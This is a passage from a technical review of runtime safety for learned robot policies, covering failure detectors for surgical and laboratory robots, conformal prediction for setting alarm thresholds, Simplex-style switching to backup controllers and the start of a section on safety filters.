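| Alarm rule and threshold | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores, strict threshold | 72% | 16% |
| Either score, constant threshold | 93% | 57% |
| Either score, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |

The 78 percent figure comes from the first row. If a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, those rates produce about 33 false alarms and four or five true ones. Operators would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

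Römer and colleagues chose the window length and the type of threshold by comparing results on the test runs, which included failures. They did the same for the competing methods, so the ranking of methods is fair, but a factory with no recorded failures could not choose these settings this way.

### A surgical detector that checks the outcome of each movement

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, submitted July 2026) describes a detector that checks whether the robot's commands have their usual effect. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. Huang and colleagues train it on successful demonstrations to predict which images normally follow, given the last four images and the next four commands.

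Several outcomes may be normal, so the world model learns a distribution of them by learning to turn random numbers from a bell curve into descriptions of plausible images. During a run, the detector waits for the real image and reverses this process. Abnormal outcomes lead back to numbers farther from the centre of the bell curve than ordinary ones do, so the detector uses the squared distance from the centre as its score. A simpler detector that predicted one outcome and measured the error caught only 19.7 percent of failures with the same camera and world model.

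Huang and colleagues tested two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and putting a ring over a post, and two on a real da Vinci research robot, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt. The test included 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful runs.

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| World model, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Learned novelty score (logpZO), wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
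| World model, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Random network distillation, wrist camera | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 29.4% | 0% |

The position of the camera matters as much as the method. The detector caught 18 of 20 insecure grasps of the needle with the wrist camera and none with the fixed camera. A hospital whose only view comes from an endoscope some distance away might get results closer to those of the fixed camera.

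The headline figure also depends on the mix of failures. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7 percent of the 230 failures that Huang and colleagues caused deliberately, for instance by opening the gripper, but 87.8 percent of the 90 that arose naturally. All the tissue was synthetic, and one operator gave all the demonstrations. Even at its best, the detector missed 14 of 320 failures, or one in 23, whereas the earlier calculation for performance level d assumed one in 10,000 for the protective stop.

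When it did detect a failure, it raised the alarm about a second after the failure began, on average. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is meant to raise the alarm before the robot moves. It trains a detector on images from successful and failed runs, then trains a second network to predict the detector's input after a proposed movement. The detector checks both the current scene and the predicted one. Predicting the outcome adds about 14 milliseconds per plan. In real-robot tests on three tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 71 to 90 percent.

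Their comparison also shows that the rankings are unstable. Depending on the policy, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy in simulation ranged from 56 to 87 percent and FIPER's from 60 to 87 percent. With OpenVLA, FIPER had the highest accuracy of any detector, 81 percent, but on average it detected failures 81 percent of the way through a failed run. Results for the same detector also vary between studies. SAFE-MLP's accuracy with OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO tasks was 69 percent in this study and at least 77 percent in the one by Park and colleagues, who used different thresholds and divided the tasks differently.

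### Confident failures

Most of these scores look for signs that the policy is unsure or the scene unfamiliar, but a policy can also fail smoothly in a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. This gap is serious because Fei and colleagues found that some policies largely ignore their instructions.

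The same problem arises when a robot uses a general-purpose model to choose what to pick up. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) found that most failures in 70 real-robot trials per method came from choosing the wrong object. With policies built on GPT-5.1, these failures came from overconfident choices in highly uncertain situations.

Errors can also start outside the policy. Huang and colleagues made a simulated needle slip in the gripper in 20 runs. Disagreement among policies and the entropy of plans detected none of these failures, presumably because the policies kept planning as usual. The world model detected all 20 from the wrist camera, because the needle no longer moved as expected from the commands. But it would probably not detect a robot picking up the wrong needle, since each movement would have its normal effect.

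Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model that monitors the run and checks whether the robot is doing the right task. Early results are poor. One such model, using the wrist camera, detected 17.8 percent of the surgical failures and raised false alarms in 16.2 percent of successful runs. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the same model took 2.3 seconds per check and was less accurate than their small classifier. It has only eight billion parameters, and a larger model might be more accurate, though probably slower.

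### Learning from failures or reacting to novelty

Classifiers such as SAFE have the best average results on unseen tasks, but they need failures to learn from. Gu and colleagues used 390 failed runs on their real arm. A factory could collect that many by dropping plastic parts, but no laboratory will drop vials of tert-butyllithium to train a detector, and no hospital will let a robot cut arteries. Developers can stage failures with water-filled vials or in simulation, but Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well their detector transfers from simulation to real robots.

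Novelty detectors avoid this problem because successful runs are easy to collect. But they raise alarms at a new brand of gloves or a different lamp, even when the policy handles the change well. Low published false-alarm rates can understate this weakness. Huang and colleagues measured theirs on successful runs without deliberate changes. The FIPER tests included successful runs in altered scenes, which is probably one reason it raised many false alarms.

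How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of stopping the robot. Where a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment, Römer and colleagues suggest letting either of their scores trigger an alarm. With the constant threshold, that rule would interrupt 57 percent of successful runs. This may be tolerable for a factory arm that restarts in seconds, but much less so for a surgical robot that halts halfway through a stitch.

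## Setting alarm thresholds with conformal prediction

To turn a failure score into an alarm, an engineer must set a threshold. With conformal prediction, the engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and calculates the threshold from past successful runs. Robot researchers favour the method because, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out, it needs little data and no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It also has a short proof, though the proof covers less than many readers would expect.

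### Ranking the highest scores

The engineer lets the policy work until it has completed n successful runs, and notes the highest score in each. After sorting these n values from lowest to highest, the engineer takes as the threshold the value ranked

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th value, the second highest. In later runs, the alarm goes off as soon as the score exceeds it.

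This works because the highest score of a 20th successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 percent. In general the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and the formula keeps this at or below α whatever the score measures.

The "+ 1" accounts for the new run, and leaving it out matters when there are few runs. With 10 runs and α = 0.1, the full formula gives the highest value, which a new successful run exceeds 9 percent of the time. Without the "+ 1", it gives the ninth value, and the rate doubles to 18 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the "+ 1" and therefore treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

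Strict false-alarm rates take many runs, because k cannot be larger than n. This means that n must be at least 1/α − 1:

| Chosen false-alarm rate | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 999 |

A laboratory arm that does 50 runs a day would take about 20 days to complete 999 successful runs. With exactly the minimum number of runs, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one odd run determines it. Huang and colleagues used the minimum for their surgical detector, with 19 runs and α = 0.05. Across four separately trained versions, the detector raised false alarms in 4.7 percent of successful runs with the wrist camera, close to the chosen 5 percent. They calibrated each camera separately, so a robot that stops when either camera's score is above its threshold could have a false-alarm rate of up to 10 percent.

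### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold works poorly if the score normally rises during a run. Suppose successful runs average a score of 2 early on and 6 near the end. The threshold must be above the normal late scores, at 9 for example, so an early score of 5 would not trigger an alarm even though it is highly unusual.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced a detector called FAIL-Detect whose threshold follows the normal course of the score. They divide the successful runs into two groups. From the first group they calculate the average score μ(t) at each moment and a typical spread w(t). For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation above the average, in units of that spread:

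R = max over t of (s(t) − μ(t)) / w(t)

The threshold at each moment is μ(t) + q·w(t), where q is a high-ranking value of these deviations and w(t) is the spread. If q is 3, μ(t) rises from 2 to 6 and w(t) rises from 0.5 to 1, the threshold rises from 3.5 to 9. The early score of 5 is above 3.5, so it sets off the alarm. *SAFE* uses the same construction.

Each run contributes only one number to the ranking, so the false-alarm rate still applies to the whole run. If engineers instead set a separate 5 percent threshold for each of 20 independent moments, 64 percent of successful runs would have at least one false alarm. The sensitive threshold behind FIPER's main results treats moments separately in this way, and Römer and colleagues say that their proof does not cover it. Their target false-alarm rates averaged 5.5 percent, but this threshold produced 35 percent. The strict threshold, which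 the proof does cover, came closer at 16 percent, although many test scenes differed from the calibration scenes.

Xu and colleagues also tried the changing threshold on STAC, the older score that compares successive plans. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. In one, the average alarm time fell from step 352 to step 119, while a successful run took 151 steps. Accuracy improved in five settings and fell in three.

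Dividing the runs into two groups leaves fewer for the ranking. In five of the eight real-robot calibrations by Xu and colleagues, the second group had between 12 and 18 runs, although α = 0.05 requires 19. With 12 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 7.7 percent. When Xu and colleagues varied α between 0.01 and 0.1 on the real robot, the results hardly changed, because the threshold was already near the highest value available.

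### What exactly is guaranteed

The alarm will go off in at most a fraction α of new successful runs, provided they are of the same kind as the calibration runs. This limit applies to the average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected.

The last condition is easy to overlook because an engineer collects only one calibration set. Its 19 runs may all happen to have unusually low scores, making the threshold too low for as long as the robot uses it. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, about one calibration set in twelve gives a false-alarm rate above 20 percent.

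This averaging also explains why the method needs little data. Conformal prediction can set a threshold for a 5 percent error rate from 19 cases, whereas showing with 95 percent confidence that a fixed warning system errs less than 5 percent of the time takes 59 cases without an error. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, think the weaker guarantee is better suited to an individual driver, who will rarely need the warning more than once, than to a company with a large fleet. A factory that copies one threshold to a thousand arms is like the company, because an unrepresentative calibration set affects all of them.

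*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee by choosing the threshold so that the false-alarm rate holds, with a stated confidence, for the calibration set actually collected. This requires independent runs, and more of them. At 95 percent confidence, the minimum rises from 9 runs to 29 for a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and from 999 to 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. An engineer needs the same 2,995 runs, all successful, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

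### Why missed failures are not covered

The calibration set contains only successful runs, so it provides no information about the scores of failed ones. A detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy the guarantee, and so would one that draws its scores from a random number generator. With α = 0.1, the random detector would raise an alarm in 10 percent of successful runs and 10 percent of failed ones, missing 90 percent of failures.

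α also does not measure how reliable an alarm is. *SAFE* describes a score above the threshold as grounds to declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which is easy to misread as the probability that the robot is failing. As with FIPER, most alarms are false when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 1 percent of runs and the detector catches 80 percent of failures, only 14 percent of alarms are correct at α = 0.05.

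To limit missed failures, engineers have to calibrate the alarm threshold on failures. For warning systems, Luo and colleagues choose the largest acceptable share of missed dangers, ε, and set the threshold from about 1/ε dangerous cases. For a robot, an engineer could take the highest score from each of 19 failed runs and raise an alarm whenever a new score reaches the second lowest of these values. The alarm would then miss a new failure of the same kind at most 10 percent of the time. In tests on driver warnings and robotic grasping, their method kept missed dangers within the chosen rate, with false alarms below 1 percent in many set-ups.

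The earlier calculation for performance level d assumed a protective stop that misses one dangerous movement in 10,000, and calibrating to that rate takes 9,999 failed runs. Someone also has to mark when the harm occurred in each run, since a score that peaks after a vial has broken should not count as a detection. The failures must resemble those that occur in use, and staged ones may be easier to detect, as they were for Huang and colleagues. Calibrating on failures also doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, which depends on how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones. If some failures look almost normal, catching them requires a threshold so low that many successful runs exceed it too.

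### How exchangeability breaks

The proof assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable. This means that if somebody shuffled the recordings of all 20 runs and removed the dates, nothing in the recordings would make any one of them more likely to be the new run. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence, but everyday changes in a workplace can violate it.

A new lamp can raise a novelty score in every run, including successful ones. So can a new task, because the detector has never processed a normal run of it. Retraining the policy changes its internal values, so a score computed from them may differ even if the arm moves exactly as before. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that even updating robots' safety margins changes how they behave, which may invalidate a threshold calculated earlier. *Foundational World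 Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in what operators do as sources of change. Even without any such change, 19 runs from a single afternoon may not be exchangeable with one from the following week.

Experiments differ on how well thresholds work outside the conditions they were calibrated on. On tasks missing from the calibration set, the detectors in *SAFE* roughly kept to the chosen false-alarm rate on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. Park and colleagues found that their scores for successful runs looked similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and concluded that their thresholds transfer well in practice. Lee and Har applied their thresholds unchanged to altered scenes but correctly claimed the guarantee only for the original ones.

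In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run, and thresholds from normal runs still worked. They also changed two tasks on real arms. In one, the arms had learned to fold a flat towel, but the towel started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In the other, a green towel replaced the white one used to wipe up a spill. With the old thresholds, most detectors got worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That is a reasonable defence of the detectors, but the intended false-alarm rate no longer held.

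### SAFECAST and tests under changed conditions

In *SAFECAST* (August 2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues tested whether a detector copes better with changes if its developers show it some beforehand. In simulation, they added distracting objects to the scene or had a language model reword the instruction. On a real arm, they also changed the background, introduced new objects, rearranged the scene and used instructions containing negations. They reran the policy under each change and used the new runs to train a SAFE-style detector, to calibrate its threshold, or both. For the real arm, this took about 60 extra runs per policy.

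Further tests of the detectors covered other changes, including different lighting and starting poses. In simulation, each policy made 2,406 runs, and π0 completed 64 percent of them and OpenVLA 29 percent. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | Alarm in every run | SAFE, no changed runs | Changed runs in training | Changed runs in calibration | Both |
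|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Adding changed runs helped in every setting, mostly through training. But on the real arm with π0, every version did worse than an alarm that always sounds. SAFE also did slightly worse than that alarm with π0-FAST. All these scores come from changed conditions, so they show that the baseline is weak there, but not how much of that weakness the changes caused.

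The figures are averages over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, which allow far more false alarms than most users would accept. At α = 0.05, adding changed runs only to the calibration set lowered the F1 score in all four settings, by 0.004 to 0.048. A likely reason is that successful runs in cluttered scenes have higher scores, so including them raises the threshold, which prevents false alarms but causes some failures to be missed. When changed runs were also added to the training set, F1 at α = 0.05 rose in all four settings, including from 0.15 to 0.24 for π0 on the real arm.

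Rajaprakash and colleagues found that the detector usually did worse when trained and calibrated on a broad mixture of lighting, table textures and sentence forms than on distracting objects and rewordings alone. A detector trained in simulation, with a threshold set from changed runs on the real arm, scored 0.52 on real runs, compared with 0.48 for one developed entirely on the smaller set of real data. This is encouraging for laboratories and hospitals that cannot stage real failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

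### Repairing the threshold

The simplest repair is to recalibrate after a change. Xu and colleagues collected successful runs in each new setting and calculated a separate threshold, which improved the results on the real robot. This restores the guarantee for the new setting, but it requires somebody to notice the change and at least 19 more successful runs for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Until those runs are complete, the robot works with an invalid threshold or none.

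If the change affects only how often familiar situations occur, the engineer can weight the old calibration runs instead of collecting new ones. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration runs involved brown vials and the rest clear ones, but half of all vials will be brown from now on. The engineer counts each brown run five times and each clear run 0.56 times, then finds the threshold from the weighted ranking. The guarantee holds if the weights are right. This method can't account for a type of vial that never appeared in calibration, because there are no runs to weight.

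Engineers can also build in a margin for a limited change in conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on mathematical optimisation, proves a general result that the error rate after such a change is at most α + ρ, where ρ is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, the false alarm rate is at most 7 percent, and an engineer who wants at most 5 percent can set α to 0.03. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a similar approach, which enlarges the error margins around a predicted movement according to an assumed limit on the change. For missed failures, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives a bound that loosens by the same kind of term. All three need a limit on the size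 of the change, and engineers cannot determine that limit by inspecting a new lamp. If the lamp pushes every score above its old range, ρ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

Adaptive thresholds need no such limit. After each successful run, the robot's software updates its working value of α by the rule

new α = old α + γ(target − e)

where e is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 if not, and γ is a small step size. False alarms therefore raise the threshold, and quiet runs slowly lower it. Whatever changes in the workplace, the average false-alarm rate approaches the target in the long run. With a target of 5 percent and γ = 0.05, it is within about two percentage points after 1,000 successful runs.

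This is the only one of these repairs whose guarantee still holds when conditions change in an unknown way, but the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate over a long period. It allows a burst of false alarms on the day the lamp is replaced, and it does not cover the next run or missed failures. The method also requires knowing which alarms were false. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded unless a person checks the scene or lets the robot continue. Letting it continue is too dangerous when the alarm might mean that a needle is heading for a blood vessel.

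## Switching from a learned policy to a backup controller

After an alarm, something other than the learned policy has to control the robot. Many designs use a backup controller, a simpler, conventionally written program that engineers can analyse in advance. The best-known way to combine the two is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes its purpose as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on dangerous machines and to update control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

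### A trusted controller and a switch

Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot verify a faster one. They let the faster program rearrange the list and then check that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however many faults the faster program has.

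Robot movements are harder to check, because there is often no test of whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If it could, the machine carries out the command, even if it is a mistake. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

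### Why a late switch is useless

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this condition with a backup controller that only brakes. If a vehicle moves at speed v and can decelerate at a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The backup can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

A hospital delivery robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the backup takes over when the robot is 0.5 metres from a bed, the robot hits the bed at 0.87 metres per second even at full braking. At 20 commands a second, the robot also moves 7.5 centimetres between commands, so the backup must take over before the distance falls below about 0.83 metres. If an alarm came a second after a failure began, as it did on average with Huang and colleagues'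 surgical detector, this robot would travel another 1.5 metres in that time.

The general definition works for any machine whose movements engineers can predict. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot carries out command a in state s, and let β(s) be the backup's command. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the robot never leaves under the backup:

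if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

The switch passes on the policy's command a only if f(s, a) is in R. Otherwise it sends β(s), which keeps the robot in R by definition. A robot that starts in R therefore stays there. This argument makes no assumption about the policy, so it holds for a network of any size and still holds after retraining.

This approach assumes that the robot can measure its state and that f is accurate. The switch and the backup must also run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating-system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection. Engineers also have to calculate R, and they usually settle for a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable. If this set is much too small, the backup takes over when there is no danger, and the learned policy controls the robot for little of the time.

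### Simplex on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested the architecture on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The backup was a conventional path-following controller, and they calculated the positions and headings from which it could bring the robot back without exceeding that limit. They then introduced faults, which in simulation meant reversing the main controller's steering. The switch predicted the robot's future state and brought in the backup if it could not recover from that state. The table shows the largest distance from the path for different prediction times.

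| Prediction time | Simulation with the equations used in the proof | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | Real robot, circular paths | Limit exceeded on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 times in 48 interventions |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 times in 58 |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 times in 129 |
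| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | never in 70 |

Predicting a single command ahead was enough as long as the robot moved exactly according to the equations. The real robot deviated from them, so the backup took over too late and the robot ended up as much as 11 metres off its path. Predicting further ahead solved the problem by triggering the switch earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found the right prediction time by trial. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that a threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee. Even if the 70 interventions were independent and none led to a violation, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.2 percent at 95 percent confidence.

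Jäger and colleagues then let a network trained by imitation drive the robot around an urban test track. In three runs, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the backup took over about once per run for a second or less. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average, so the switch needs very little computing power. Calculating the recoverable set took much longer, about 100 minutes for each backup controller, even though only two numbers, the sideways error and the heading error, described the robot's state. The state of an arm holding a vial takes more numbers to describe, because the arm has seven joints, each with its own speed, and the vial may also slip or tilt.

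### Giving control back

In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over. Phan and colleagues return control to the learned policy when a simulation predicts that it would not trigger another switch within a set time. They also retrain the policy while the backup is in control, and they compared two ways of doing this on a simulated pendulum. Policies trained on the backup's corrections still produced an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while policies penalised for their own unrecoverable commands produced none.

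Repeated switching can also prevent a robot from finishing its task, because each time the policy regains control, it may undo more progress than the backup made. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) counts the lost progress as a debt that the backup must make up before the policy resumes, and proves under stated conditions that the robot then reaches its goal after a finite number of switches. The paper also reports 24 trials of the switching on a 6,000-kilogram robot.

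### SAFE-CHEM, a backup for laboratory glassware

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, August 2026) also uses a backup controller, for an arm that handles vials and beakers, but triggers it when separately trained copies of the policy disagree.

They trained the copies in simulation on three tasks: lifting an object for inspection, moving it from one instrument to another, and inserting a vial into a rack. For each task, people recorded 10 demonstrations, and software generated 4,000 variations from them. Each of 15 policies learned from a random quarter of these variations. The policies receive 29 numbers, including the positions of the object and its target, instead of camera images.

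During a run, every policy in the ensemble computes a command 50 times a second, and the arm carries out the average. The software also calculates the variance across the policies for each of the command's seven components. To set the thresholds, Jones and colleagues first ran the ensemble without a backup and collected the variances from every moment of the successful runs. They smoothed the distribution for each component and used its 90th, 95th or 99th percentile as the threshold.

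At the 90th percentile, a tenth of the moments in successful runs are above the threshold, so switching at the first high value would interrupt nearly every run. The software therefore counts the high values in the last 9 or 10 commands. It flags a component when the count reaches 8, and switches when it has flagged more than two components. Jones and colleagues chose 8 because it best separated failed runs from successful ones, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.91. A conformal threshold on each run's highest score limits the share of successful runs that the switch interrupts, but these settings do not. They also delay the switch, because 8 commands take 0.16 seconds, during which an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 4 centimetres.

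The backup is a rule-based program that divides each task into phases, with conditions for starting and ending each one. It is slower than the learned policies. Jones and colleagues ran every combination of task, ensemble size and threshold 3 × 100 times in simulation. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for the smallest and largest ensembles.

| Task | Policies | No switching | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
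|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 5 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| Lifting | 15 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Pick-and-place | 5 | 63.7 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 89.3 |
| Pick-and-place | 15 | 83.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| Insertion | 5 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Insertion | 15 | 42.0 | 68.0 | 64.3 | 59.7 |

Switching helped in every case, most in pick-and-place with five policies. The ensemble itself also helped with insertion, where a single policy succeeded in only 21.3 percent of runs. Jones and colleagues do not report how often the backup succeeds on its own. If the backup alone would complete 98 percent of pick-and-place runs, the main benefit of the combination would be speed.

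### More successes without fewer accidents

Jones and colleagues separately counted safety failures, meaning runs in which the arm dropped the object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. In pick-and-place, a single policy failed this way in 11.3 percent of runs, and one of the ensembles without switching did so in 6.0 percent. With switching at the 95th or 99th percentile, the rate was between 1.7 and 3.0 percent.

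In insertion, a single policy had a safety failure in 62.3 percent of runs. One of the ensembles without switching had a rate of 21.0 percent, while all nine combinations with switching had higher rates, from 22.7 to 34.7 percent. The rate of 21.0 percent varied considerably between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the figures support the researchers' own statement that switching brought no safety benefit in this task. The improvement over a single policy came from the ensemble. (The text also attributes about 16 percent of the single policy's failures to timeouts, but the tabulated rates imply 16 percent of all runs, or 21 percent of failures.)

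Success seems to have risen here without a fall in accidents because the backup mostly completed runs that would otherwise have timed out. Even in the best case for insertion, with 68 percent success, a laboratory that racks 50 vials a day would drop or tip about 11 of them. In *SafeLab*, a simulated benchmark of 64 laboratory tasks, policies also succeed much more often than they succeed safely, especially when handling liquids and rearranging glassware with two arms.

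In SAFE-CHEM, the backup sometimes failed to help, for two reasons. Sometimes the learned policy left a vial slightly out of place in the rack, but the variance stayed below the threshold, so the system did not switch to the backup. The backup also could not correct some of these misplaced vials. The rack supports only the lower half of a vial, so one released at an angle tends to topple, and neither controller can then complete the task. Jones and colleagues suggest adding force sensors, which might detect a badly seated vial before the gripper opens.

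In other runs the switch itself caused the accident. The backup sometimes took over at a bad moment while the arm was lifting an object, and tipped the object over. In lifting with ten policies, safety failures rose from zero without switching to 0.7 percent, or about two runs in 300, with switching at the 99th percentile. That is too few to measure the effect, but it shows that a rule-based controller with readable rules can still be unsafe if it cannot work from the position in which the policy leaves the arm.

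The test on a real arm covered only pick-and-place, and Jones and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the success rate or the safety-failure rate. The policies ran inside the simulator, which sent target joint positions to the arm. The test shows that the software can operate the arm, but not how often switching to the backup controller prevents accidents with real glass.

### Why disagreement does not give a Simplex guarantee

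The Simplex proof requires the switch to act whenever the next state would be outside the recoverable set. For SAFE-CHEM to offer the same guarantee, the variance would have to exceed its threshold in every such case, and someone would have to calculate the backup controller's recoverable set. Jones and colleagues establish neither condition, and they acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to eliminate all safety violations.

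Variance is likely to be low in some dangerous situations. All 15 policies learned from variations on the same 10 demonstrations, so they may make the same mistakes. On a real robot they would also share measurements. If a camera's estimate of a transparent vial's position is off by 2 centimetres, every policy receives the wrong position, and all of them may output a movement that knocks the vial over. Variance can also rise too late. In the braking example, 15 policies could all keep commanding the robot forward until it was half a metre from the bed, where an alarm would not prevent the collision.

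Retraining leaves a Simplex guarantee intact but can invalidate a threshold on variance or another failure score. The new policies may also carry the vial along a route where nobody has tested switching to the backup. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a check after each update that fallback and safe-abort assumptions still hold.

The variance trigger can still be useful because recoverable states are much harder to calculate for a grasp, which depends on friction and the shape of a vial, than for distances and speeds. For an arm handling glassware, a reasonable design would use a Simplex switch to prevent collisions and a variance trigger to reduce bad grasps. Engineers could then claim a proof that the arm avoids collisions, if the proof's assumptions hold, but only a measured failure rate for grasps.

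### When stopping is dangerous

Braking works as a backup for a delivery robot because a stationary robot usually remains safe, and a state is recoverable only if every later state is also safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the backup in a ground-collision avoidance system is a predefined roll and pull, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. Stopping can also be unsafe for hospital and laboratory robots. If a surgical robot freezes with a needle halfway through tissue, the patient's breathing moves the tissue against the needle. If a laboratory arm stops while adding a reagent to a hot flask, the reaction continues.

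The safe response depends on the stage of the task. An arm carrying a closed vial across an empty bench can simply stop. If the vial is open and contains tert-butyllithium, the arm should close it or return it to an air-free container before stopping. A suturing robot might have to release the tension on the thread and let the instrument follow the tissue until a surgeon takes over. Engineers have to check each of these responses as a separate backup with its own recoverable states.

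*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) gives similar advice for factories, where stopping an action midway can also create risks. Engineers should define approved exit states, then test the robot by withdrawing, at random points, its permission to act. They should compare its behaviour with the plan and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. Existing industrial standards for machine states and batch processes may already define some exits, but engineers need to verify that these cover the robot's actions.

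Some states are safe only for a while. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Stopping the pump prevents an overdose, although the patient may be in pain. Phan and colleagues tested their method on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin. Stopping an insulin pump prevents a further fall in blood sugar, but a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. A backup that stops the insulin therefore needs a time limit and a plan for what to do when it expires.

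After some actions, no backup can restore safety. Once a robot has cut an artery, stopping leaves the patient bleeding, and the state is recoverable only if a backup or a surgeon can close the vessel in time. The switch has to check this before the cut. For the vial in SAFE-CHEM's rack, the last useful moment for a check is likewise just before the gripper opens.

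## Filtering a policy's movements to stay within safe limits

A Simplex switch either replaces the policy's whole command or leaves it unchanged. Near a blood vessel, replacing all of it is often unnecessary, because the command may be dangerous in only one direction and the tool could safely keep moving sideways. A safety filter changes the command just enough to keep the robot in a set of states defined as safe. Many robot filters use a control barrier function, which limits the next command based on the robot's distance from danger.

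### How a barrier function limits commands

A control barrier function is a number h, calculated from the robot's state x, that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a surgical tool, h might be the distance to the nearest forbidden tissue. The filter permits only commands under which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

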